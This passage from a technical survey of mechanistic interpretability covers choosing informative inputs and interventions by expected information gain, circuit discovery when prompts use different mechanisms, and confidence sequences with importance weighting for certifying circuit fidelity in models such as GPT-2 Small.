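Gradient scores and exact ablation can also identify important components in different parts of the network. In the arithmetic search on Qwen2-7B, 37 of the 50 neurons with the highest gradient scores were in the last layer. None were in the two early layers that contained 42 of the 50 strongest neurons by ablation, so a shortlist of the top 50 by gradient would have missed all 42. Sovrano and colleagues avoided this by using the gradient scores only to trim the list, leaving tens of thousands of candidates for the group tests.

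Pruning research offers scores that also take curvature into account. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, estimates the damage from replacing a component's activation by a constant as

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\delta^2\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation on a given input, $g$ is the gradient of the loss, and $h$ is its curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. If the gradients are zero and the curvature is the same for every component, the formula reduces to ranking components by the variance of their activations, a common pruning rule.

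Asiaee shows that variance can be misleading because it can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. ReLU neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In a network of these neurons, multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes the variance 100 times as large without changing any output. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights corrects for this, because the two changes cancel.

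He rescaled the neurons of a network at random by factors between 0.01 and 100 and compared the neurons kept under each score. The corrected score always kept the same neurons, while the sets kept by variance overlapped no more than random sets would. On an image-recognition task, however, models pruned by every rule, including random choice, came within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy after further training, so that test can't show which score is best.

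These scores estimate effect size, not EIG. They assume that the replacement is a small enough change for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. In their usual form, they also omit the curvature terms that link pairs of components, which assumes that components don't interact.

### Matching components to the variables of an algorithm

A researcher who already has an algorithm in mind needs to know where each of its variables is in the network, not just which components matter. The method in *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows down the possible locations before the researcher trains an alignment map.

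For each variable in the algorithm, PLOT records how the algorithm's output changes when the variable is set to its value on another input. For each candidate location in the network, it records how the network's output changes under the corresponding swap. It then matches variables to locations so that the total difference between their effects is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem, like computing the Wasserstein distance. A version for large searches lets irrelevant locations go unmatched. Finally, PLOT tests the best matches by interchange intervention accuracy on other inputs.

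The search can proceed in stages, as in group testing, first swapping whole layers and then dividing the most promising layer into smaller parts. On a multiple-choice task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, searching all 26 layers in small blocks took 113 minutes and reached an accuracy of 0.60, while searching in two stages took 49 minutes and reached 0.83.

| Method on the multiple-choice task | Interchange accuracy | Minutes |
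|---|---|---|
| Training alignment maps across all the layers | 0.896 | 510 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then training | 0.875 | 25 |
| Two-stage PLOT alone, best version | 0.861 | 68 |
| Learned masks, best version | 0.857 | 15 |

Used as a screen, PLOT reduced the compute needed to train alignment maps by a factor of 20, with a small loss of accuracy. Used on its own, it took more than four times as long as a competing method that learns which directions in a layer's activations to swap, and the two were almost equally accurate.

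PLOT assumes that the algorithm is right, that a variable's effect remains visible when the researcher swaps a whole layer, and that similar effects indicate the same variable. Chang and colleagues do not compute EIG. Their fit uses the same batch of input pairs for every candidate, so PLOT cannot tell apart the locations of two variables that change the output in the same way on all those pairs.

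## Choosing which inputs to probe

An input is informative when rival hypotheses predict different outcomes for it. When PLOT cannot distinguish between variables, trying other inputs might therefore help even if searching more locations in the network would not.

### Two rules with the same answer

Suppose a researcher considers two rules that a model might follow on the Mary and John task: "output the first name" and "output the name that is not repeated". Both rules output "Mary" for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", so the sentence has an EIG of 0 bits. Any number of correct answers to sentences with the names in this order would leave the odds between the rules unchanged.

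If the first two names are swapped, so that the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first-name rule outputs "John" and the unrepeated-name rule outputs "Mary". If the two rules are equally likely beforehand, testing this prompt has an expected information gain (EIG) of 1 bit, or 0.531 bits if 10% of readings are wrong, and it requires no ablation.

The two sentences above don't rule out every alternative, though. A model could also output the name whose latest mention was longest ago, and that rule would give the same answers as the unrepeated-name rule on both sentences.

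| Prompt | First name | Unrepeated name | Mentioned longest ago | EIG at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary | 0 bits |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | Mary | Mary | 0.918 bits |
| John went to the store, John met Mary, and the clerk gave a drink to | John | Mary | John | 0.918 bits |

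The last two prompts together identify the rule. But the last one is an odd sentence, and the model might continue it with "them", which none of the rules predicts. This difficulty is common because researchers write hypotheses to fit ordinary inputs, so the inputs that separate the hypotheses tend to be unusual.

### From mechanistic models to controversial images

Choosing inputs this way is much older than interpretability research. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, considered cases where several possible mechanisms lead to different mathematical models of a process. After each experiment, their procedure calculates which process conditions would best discriminate among the models, and the researcher uses those conditions for the next experiment. Chick, in *Design of follow-up experiments for improving model discrimination and parameter estimation*, notes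 that Box and Hill derived their criterion from Shannon information.

Vatcheva, de Jong and Mars (2000), in *Selection of Perturbation Experiments for Model Discrimination*, extended the criterion from changing a system's inputs to changing its structure, which is closer to intervening on a network. Their example was a weight bouncing on a spring, with rival models of the spring's force. For three equally likely models, they compared removing nearly all the friction with making the weight four times as heavy, and predicted how much each change would alter the size of the bounce. The models' predicted ranges overlapped heavily for the low-friction experiment, which had an EIG of about 0.025 bits, and less for the heavier weight, which had an EIG of about 0.18 bits.

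Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, applied the idea to neural networks as models of human vision. Networks that classify ordinary test images almost perfectly nearly always agree on them, so such images can't reveal which network is most like a person. Golan and colleagues therefore generated images on which two networks disagree. To find an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score

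$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that network A gives to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if each network sees its own digit and not the other one. Whatever a person then sees, at least one network must be wrong.

The first experiment compared nine networks trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people rated 820 images for how likely each digit was to be present. There were 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of networks, and the other 100 images were ordinary digits. The best predictor of the ratings was a generative model, meaning one that learns what images of each digit look like and not just how to tell the digits apart. A second experiment with seven networks, small photographs and 60 people also favoured a partly generative model. No network in either experiment predicted people's ratings as well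 as other people's ratings did.

The ranking depended on the images. The winning model did worse on the ordinary digits alone than the networks that only learn to tell digits apart, and a conventional network did best on the ordinary photographs alone. A researcher who mixes controversial and ordinary inputs in a different proportion could therefore get a different winner, unless one hypothesis predicts well on both kinds, as the true one should.

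Golan and colleagues wrote that images would ideally be chosen by the expected reduction in entropy over the models, but that this was hard to do without strong assumptions. Their score is a reasonable substitute for one pair of networks. Suppose the two networks are equally probable, the only recorded outcome is whether a person sees a 7, and the probability each network assigns to a 7 is treated as the chance that the person sees one. An image that just reaches their cutoff of 0.75 can then have an EIG as low as 0.19 bits, while one with a score of 0.95 has at least 0.71 bits. But the score doesn't depend on how probable each network currently is, so it gives the same value to an image that separates two improbable networks as to one that separates the two most probable ones.

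Adjusting an input gradually works for images because pixel values are continuous. For a language model, whose inputs are discrete words, it is simpler to write a list of sentence templates and compute the EIG of each.

### What a contrast pair can reveal

Activation patching requires two inputs, and it can detect only what differs between them. If a component has the same activation in the clean and corrupted runs, copying the activation from one run to the other changes nothing, no matter what the component does.

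In the standard Mary and John pair, the clean and corrupted sentences are identical up to the giver's name. Activations in GPT-2 Small depend only on the current and earlier positions, so every activation before that name is also identical. Patching any of them has an effect of exactly 0 and an EIG of 0.

The choice of corrupted sentence also determines which signals a researcher can find at later positions. The table lists three ways to corrupt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

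| Corrupted sentence | What changes | A signal the swap cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name is repeated | "Some name occurs twice" |
| Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | Whether a name is repeated | "The first name is Mary" |
| Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | Who the people are | "The second name is the repeated one" |

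A component can thus be missing from a circuit because it plays no part in the behaviour, or because it does the same thing in both runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model reads a series of random words, then the opening words again, and has to continue with the word that followed them the first time. Their clean and corrupted prompts had 21 tokens each and differed only in the last five, where the corrupted prompt had random words instead of the repeated opening. What components did at the first 16 positions still affected the answer but was the same in both runs, so swapping activations directly tested only what they did at the last five.

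### Choosing the input and the intervention together

Some experiments are informative only when a particular input is combined with a particular intervention. Suppose a model gives the unrepeated name whether it comes first or second in the sentence, but can also fall back on the first name if it loses track of the repetition. The researcher wants to know whether head A carries the repetition signal or the first-name signal. The table gives the model's output under each hypothesis.

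| Experiment | A carries repetition | A carries first name | EIG at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John …, John", no ablation | Mary | Mary | 0 bits |
| "John and Mary …, John", no ablation | Mary | Mary | 0 bits |
| "Mary and John …, John", ablate A | Mary | Mary | 0 bits |
| "John and Mary …, John", ablate A | John | Mary | 1 bit |

The only reliable approach is to score whole experiments, each combining a sentence with an ablation. A researcher who chose the sentence first, without an ablation in mind, would find that both sentences provide 0 bits and might keep the useless one. Using only the "Mary and John" order would lead the researcher to conclude that ablating A was pointless. With 500 sentences and the 10,440 single and double ablations in GPT-2 Small, there are 5.2 million experiments, though sentences from the same template usually give the same predictions and can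 share one score.

### One dataset, two mechanisms

Researchers usually average results over hundreds of prompts, which makes sense if the model handles all of them in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption by deliberately violating it. They combined equal parts of two unrelated tasks in one dataset and ran ordinary circuit discovery on the mixture. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which a prompt states which object is in which box and the model has to recall what one of the boxes contains.

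They scored each circuit by faithfulness, which here means the share of the intact model's logit difference that the circuit recovers by itself. Each circuit contained 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

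The mixed circuit scored at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, so a researcher could not tell from its scores that it combined two mechanisms. All but 2% of its edges were in at least one of the single-task circuits.

The same could happen within what researchers regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the kind of words. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from other variants of the same task. Across three language models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Four of those 7 pairs came from the Mary and John task, and the other 3 came from entity binding.

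A circuit's faithfulness could differ greatly between prompt variants. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues then tried to find the groups without being told which variant each prompt belonged to. They computed attribution scores for every edge on each prompt, clustered prompts with similar scores, and found a circuit for each cluster. The clustering completely separated prompts from different tasks. It also separated the variants in all 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, although the researchers had set the number of clusters in advance. In 4 of these 7 pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, and in one more the separation was weaker. Splitting the prompts at random produced such a separation in 2 of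 the 7. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

### What pooling does to the probabilities

A Bayesian calculation that assumes a single mechanism can be badly wrong when different prompts in the dataset use different mechanisms. Suppose head A alone produces a behaviour on half the prompts and head B alone produces it on the other half. A researcher considers only the hypotheses "A alone" and "B alone", assumes that 10% of readings are wrong, and ablates A on 100 randomly drawn prompts.

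Each time the behaviour breaks, the odds for "A alone" are multiplied by 9, and each time it survives they are divided by 9. On average it breaks on 50 of the 100 prompts. But a sample with 55 breaks and 45 survivals is quite ordinary, and it gives odds of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in favour of "A alone". In 92% of samples of this size, the researcher ends up more than 98% sure of one of the two accounts. Chance determines which account that is, and each is wrong for half the prompts.

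Adding a compromise to the list of accounts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that, under a third account, both heads contribute on every prompt, so ablating either one breaks the behaviour half the time. With 50 breaks in 100 prompts, the data favour this account over each of the others by about $10^{22}$ to 1. The posterior then concentrates on a mechanism that the model doesn't use on any prompt. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding could lead to the same mistake.

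Testing more prompts of the same kind can't correct the error, even if the researcher adds the true account, "A on some prompts, B on others". The true account and the compromise both predict a 50% chance of a break when A is ablated on a random prompt, so the EIG between them is 0. The researcher can instead ablate A and B separately on the same prompt and record whether the results differ. If 10% of readings are wrong, the true account predicts that the results will differ 82% of the time, while the compromise predicts 50% if the two results are independent. At even odds between the two accounts, each prompt tested this way has an EIG of 0.085 bits.

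Averaging over prompts before comparing the two heads discards this information, but keeping it makes the number of hypotheses grow quickly. If each of three groups of prompts may fit a different one of the four accounts of the two heads, there are 64 combinations.

### Different circuits, same computation

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and see two mechanisms where there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occurred in the models' training data, then drew the words of each copying prompt from a single band. Although the task was the same in every band, circuits from different bands shared slightly fewer edges than circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also consistently bigger. These differences made it look as though the models handled rare and common words differently.

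Tests of what the circuits did contradicted this. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all conditions and added the edges found for only one. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition the edges came from. The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

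These tests might have been unable to detect a second mechanism, so the researchers built a case that had one. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue at the start. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of −6%.

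Rai et al. and Bayat Makou et al. both test circuits on inputs other than those used to find them, and they agree that a circuit found on one dataset may not be the only mechanism, or the only circuit, for the task. They reach opposite conclusions partly because they varied different things. Replacing common words with rare ones does not change the computation the task requires, but moving the queried object from first to eighth place, or adding a third person to the Mary and John sentence, may change it.

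Rai and colleagues cite low edge overlap between circuits as a sign of different mechanisms. Where neither circuit transferred, the median pair shared 45% of their combined edges, compared with about 55% for other pairs. But in Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted repeatedly from a single frequency band shared only 38.5%, even though they did the same computation. The models and discovery methods differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but an overlap of 45% is weak evidence of different mechanisms by itself.

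One-way transfer is ambiguous too. Pythia-1.4B's circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while its circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the circuits. Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same share of the edges, so that explanation doesn't directly apply to their 86 one-way pairs. But a harder variant may need more edges than an easier one, and a circuit limited to 5% of the edges could fail on it for that reason. The 7 pairs with no transfer in either direction are much better evidence for separate mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total. Swapping activations between the variants in those pairs would be a more direct test.

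The order of the names may also change the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found different circuits for different templates of the Mary and John task, including templates that differed in name order. Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuits transferred between templates. If name order changes the mechanism, a researcher who adds "John and Mary" sentences to separate the two rules could unknowingly pool two mechanisms.

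### Sorting inputs by where a hypothesis holds

A researcher can group inputs by whether a particular hypothesis works on them, instead of by their circuits. Li, Tan and colleagues do this with interchange interventions in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). They connect two inputs if swapping the relevant activations, in both directions, gives the output the hypothesis predicts. Then they search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to it. Testing every pair among 1,000 inputs takes 999,000 swaps, because each pair needs one in each direction.

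They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$$

where each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ is true for half the inputs. The formula $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$ gives the same answer for every input, so no choice of input can show which one the model uses without an intervention. Li and colleagues hypothesised that a certain location held the final answer, $o_5$, and found that swaps there matched the prediction about 78% of the time.

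Sorting the inputs into two groups explained the score. One group contained only inputs where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was false, so the answer was $o_3$, and the other contained only inputs where it was true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them, which suggested that the location held only $o_3$. If so, 81% of random swaps would match the prediction, which is close to the observed figure. Li and colleagues then made $o_1 \wedge o_2$ a separate variable, repeated the procedure on it, and recovered the original formula.

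But high agreement within a group can be misleading. When $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true, the answer is always true, so swaps between two such inputs would succeed even at a location the computation doesn't use. These swaps have an EIG of 0 about what the location holds. Only swaps between groups and swaps among inputs where the answer can vary test the hypothesis.

On an entity-binding task in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the groups were more informative. The hypothesis was that the model finds an item by its position in a list of ten. Only 24% of the input pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last, and poorly for the six in between. A classifier that used the model's internal features picked out new inputs on which 98% of swaps succeeded. The difference between positions fits evidence from Rai and colleagues that position affects how a model retrieves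 an item, although they compared circuits in other models and didn't test a position variable.

Li and colleagues looked for directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that carried a city's language separately from its country, continent and time zone. Swaps along the directions they found succeeded only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. The 98% is weak evidence that the directions carry language, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", and swapping directions unrelated to language would do the same. The informative swaps are between cities with different languages, and those mostly failed.

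## Measuring effects when experiments are chosen along the way

A success rate depends on which experiments it includes, as with the swaps between cities. A researcher who picks experiments for their expected information gain (EIG), or to find failures, changes the mix of experiments with every choice.

### From 10% to 55% and back

Suppose a proposed circuit makes the wrong prediction for 10% of the interventions in some population, and the researcher can recognise these cases. Before each run, the researcher flips a coin. If it lands heads, they draw an intervention at random from the whole population, and if it lands tails, they choose one of the known failures. The raw failure rate is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 55%.

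Importance weighting corrects this. It multiplies each result by the intervention's probability in the population, divided by the probability that the researcher picked it. Failures make up 10% of the population and 55% of the sample, so each one counts as 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. Each success counts as 0.9/0.45, or 2. The weighted failure rate is 0.55 × 0.18, or about 10%, which matches the population.

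| Estimate of the failure rate from 1,000 runs | Average result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Coin flip, no weights | 55% | 1.6 points |
| Coin flip, weighted failures | 10% | 0.3 points |
| Coin flip, 1 minus weighted successes | 10% | 3.1 points |

Weighting can therefore make an estimate much more or much less precise. Chance variation in the number of failures hardly matters when each counts as 0.18, but a weight of 2 doubles the effect of any chance variation in the number of successes. The gain in the third row also depends on knowing exactly which interventions fail, and researchers rarely know this.

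The weights only work if every intervention in the population had some chance of being picked. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that this excludes methods such as BALD when the top-scoring item is always picked. If a researcher always runs the experiment with the highest EIG, all the others have a probability of 0, and no weighting can recover the population average from the results. The researcher can avoid this by picking at random some of the time, or by turning the scores into probabilities and sampling from them.

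Repeats cause another problem. In a deterministic network, a researcher with a fixed list of experiments has no reason to run any of them twice, and ordinary weights are wrong for draws without replacement. Take a list of two experiments, one of which fails, and run both in random order. The first had a probability of 1/2 and gets a weight of 1. The second was the only one left, so it had a probability of 1 and gets a weight of 1/2. The estimated failure rate is 0.5 if the failure comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, which averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues derive weights that remove this bias:

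$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

Here $N$ is the length of the list, $M$ is the number of experiments the researcher runs, and $q_m$ is the probability of picking the $m$-th experiment from those remaining. All the weights are 1 if the researcher picks uniformly at random or runs the whole list.

### Why a posterior needs no weights

MacKay (1992) asked whether the way we choose data could bias our inferences. He answered with the likelihood principle, under which inferences should depend on the data we received, not on other data we might have gathered.

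The posterior is reliable only if the likelihood describes each experiment as the researcher actually ran it. In the coin-flip example, suppose 500 random draws produced 50 failures, and 500 runs on known failures produced 500 more. Let $\theta$ be the unknown failure rate in the population. A known failure fails with probability 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so those 500 runs multiply the likelihood by 1, leaving $\theta^{50}(1-\theta)^{450}$. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 10.2%. A researcher who treated all 1,000 results as random draws would use $\theta^{550}(1-\theta)^{450}$ and get 55%.

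Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, give two conditions under which adaptive choices leave the likelihood unchanged, up to a constant factor. Each outcome may depend only on the current experiment and the unknown quantity, and each choice of experiment may depend on the unknown quantity only through past results. Greedy selection by expected information gain (EIG) meets the second condition. Running 1,000 tests and then discarding every result after the running average peaked violates it, because the decision to keep a result depends on later ones.

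The odds for a hypothesis can also stay accurate when a researcher stops early. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows that if a researcher stops as soon as the odds reach 20 to 1, the hypothesis will be true in 20 out of 21 such cases, provided the cases really come from the prior. That is a strong assumption for circuits, where the prior is mostly guesswork. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that stopping rules usually matter when researchers choose priors for convenience.

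A posterior over circuits shows which account best predicts the results of whatever experiments the researcher ran. An average effect, however, is undefined until the researcher specifies the population to average over. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) therefore separates the target distribution, which defines that average, from the sampling policy, which determines which data are collected.

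### Stating what the average is over

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the measured effect of a component varies widely from one input to another, and that small changes to the data can produce a very different circuit. A patching score is therefore an estimate and should come with a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a margin of error that stays valid when the researcher checks the results repeatedly or adjusts the sampling along the way. The method, CIF, applies to any score between 0 and 1.

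CIF begins with the estimand, the quantity to be estimated:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big]$$

$X$ is an input drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the score. If $Y$ is 1 when a simplified model disagrees with the original under matching interventions, $1-\theta$ is the fidelity, which for interchange interventions is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If $Y$ is the patching score, $\theta$ is the average recovery.

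Patching scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so Asiaee clips negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. Clipping changes the quantity being estimated. For example, a head that scores 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half averages 0 before clipping and 0.25 after.

### Bounds that survive repeated looking

For a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability $1-\delta$, a researcher needs

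$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For ±0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 runs.

The fixed-sample calculation is valid for only one look at the results. A researcher who recomputes the interval after every run and stops when it looks good has many chances to stop on a wrong one. With enough runs, an ordinary 95% interval will eventually exclude the true value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability $1-\delta$, so the researcher can look at any time and stop for any reason. CIF's simplest version gives the interval after $n$ runs an error allowance of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these allowances add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. Reaching ±0.05 this way takes 4,172 runs, more than five times the fixed-sample figure.

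To allow a search for failures, CIF draws each intervention from a mixture:

$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde{q}_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The researcher can base $\tilde{q}_t$ on anything seen so far. Because each draw has probability $1-\alpha$ of coming from the target distribution, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. The coin flip sets $\alpha = 0.5$, so its maximum weight is 2. Dividing by $q_t$ cancels, in expectation, the probability of having drawn the intervention, so the weighted average has expected value $\theta$. The researcher could also derive $\tilde{q}_t$ from an EIG score, then use the same runs to update the posterior and compute the average.

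This widens the interval under Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible values. The width is multiplied by the maximum weight, so $\alpha = 0.5$ requires at least four times as many runs for the same precision. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives an example in which most weights are 5 but the largest possible one is 1,000, and recommends bounds that depend on the observed variation.

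### Betting against a candidate value

CIF gets such bounds from a method that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. For each candidate value $m$ of the average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each run on whether the score will be above or below $m$. After $n$ runs the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

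where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet and may depend on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ to $\delta$. A 95% confidence sequence therefore excludes every $m$ against which the gambler has turned 1 unit into 20.

Suppose a simplified model never disagrees with the original, and a researcher wants to rule out a disagreement rate of 10%. Asiaee caps $\lambda_t$ at 1/2 in either direction, so each agreement multiplies the money by at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, and getting from 1 to 20 takes at least 62 runs. The gambler also starts with smaller bets, which brings the total to 64. Hoeffding's version needs 889 runs because it doesn't adjust for the scores' lack of variation.

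With weighted scores, the gambler bets on $w_tY_t$ divided by the maximum weight, which shrinks the winnings. At $\alpha = 0.3$, an agreement multiplies the money by at most 1.035, and the minimum number of runs rises from 62 to 88.

### Certifying simplified digit classifiers

Asiaee first tried CIF on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. He simplified its second hidden layer of 512 units in several ways, then tested each simplified network with interchange interventions. Each test took two images and swapped every remaining unit between them with probability $p$. The table gives the number of runs needed to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90 when $p = 0.1$.

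| Simplification | Units kept | Estimated fidelity | Runs, Hoeffding | Runs, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1.000 | 889 | 64 |
| Drop the units that vary least | 256 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units by linear formulas | 256 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Drop units at random | 256 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| Drop the units that vary least | 128 | 0.917 | over 10,000 | 4,725 |

The second row shows 64 runs, the same minimum that the intact network needed, so the simplified network can't have disagreed even once in that sample. With a fidelity of 0.990, a fresh sample of 64 would contain at least one disagreement about 47% of the time and would then need more runs.

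The result for "hard pruning", another method in the experiment, looks like a fault in the set-up. Its fidelity was about 0.10, chance level for ten digits, even with 384 of the 512 units left. Dropping the same number of units at random left a fidelity of 0.988.

Betting bounds can also change the conclusion of a comparison. With 256 units and $p = 0.5$, merging units produced 3.3 percentage points less disagreement than dropping them at random, measured on the same tests. The Hoeffding margin of 6.7 points was too wide to distinguish this difference from zero, but the betting margin of 1.6 points was narrow enough.

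### Where steering the sampling helped

Adaptive sampling usually made certification slower. In the case that took 64 runs, drawing 30% of the swaps from a distribution that favoured units with large outgoing weights raised the number to 131. In a separate test that varied the share of adaptive draws, the median number of runs over three repetitions rose from 64 with none to 255 with 70%.

Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling is more useful for finding failures. He compared it with random sampling in five matched repetitions of two tasks, which were to show that a poor simplification had a fidelity below 0.70 and to certify a borderline one at 0.90.

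| Sampling | Median runs to show fidelity below 0.70 | Median runs to certify 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88 | 1,217 |
| Favour units with large outgoing weights | 201 | 1,708 |
| Favour units involved in past failures | 118 | 3,800 |

Learning from past failures beat the fixed preference for large weights in all five repetitions of the first task, and beat random sampling in three of them. But random sampling had the lowest median on both tasks, so the evidence that learning from past failures helps is weak.

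In the first task, though, about 45% of random swaps already produced a disagreement, so there was little to gain from searching for more. Steering should help most when failures are rare and the researcher wants examples to study, but these experiments did not test that. Hait also warns that a sampling policy concentrated on a few cases can lower the variance of the final estimate and still widen the confidence sequence along the way, because the rarely sampled cases get large weights.

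### Circuits in GPT-2 Small

On the Mary and John task, Asiaee measured the patching scores of five circuits with 3 to 13 heads, and all of them recovered 96% to 97% on average. Betting bounds certified 90% recovery for the 13-head circuit in 102 runs, compared with 1,875 for Hoeffding's bound. Certifying 95% recovery took 357 runs with betting bounds, and Hoeffding's bound did not certify it within the budget of 2,000 runs.

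The smallest circuit, made up of three name-mover heads, needed only 110 runs to reach a recovery of 0.90. These heads' activations from the clean run already contain the answer, so restoring them recovers it without the heads that computed it. High recovery is therefore poor evidence that a circuit is complete, even when the margin of error is narrow.

### Changing the intervention distribution

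A certificate holds only for the stated $\Pi$. One method removed half the units by dropping the least variable ones, and another did so by merging units. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, their fidelities were 0.990 and 0.984, respectively. When that chance was 50%, the fidelities were 0.689 and 0.559, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 0.90.

The choice of score began to matter at the same point. Asiaee measured disagreement by the top answer, by Kullback–Leibler divergence and by squared distance. For swap probabilities up to 20%, the confidence sequences for the three scores overlapped. At 50%, fidelity was 0.674 by top answer and 0.578 by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the confidence sequences for these two scores did not overlap. He recommends reporting results for a small family of intervention distributions, from weak to strong.

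A researcher who wants to claim high fidelity under every distribution in such a family doesn't have to tighten the individual tests. Hait explains that if the combined claim is false, it fails for at least one distribution, and the test for that distribution will wrongly pass it with probability at most $\delta$.

### Do the intervals cover the true value?

Asiaee checked the guarantee by repeating one digit evaluation 500 times in each of several configurations. In the harshest, he looked at the interval after every 10 runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a preset value. He reports that betting intervals contained the true value in 93.0% to 100% of repetitions, "always at or above" the guaranteed level. The claim is correct, because the 93.0% comes from 90% intervals, and under the same repeated looking the 95% intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time and the 99% intervals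 99.2%. Hoeffding intervals contained it every time, which is a sign that they are wider than necessary.

### Picking the best of many candidates

All these guarantees apply to a single claim chosen in advance. A sweep over GPT-2 Small's 144 heads yields 144 claims, and if each has a 95% interval, about seven of the intervals will miss the true value. The highest estimates are especially unreliable. If every head had a true recovery of 0.30 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.02, the highest estimate would be about 0.35.

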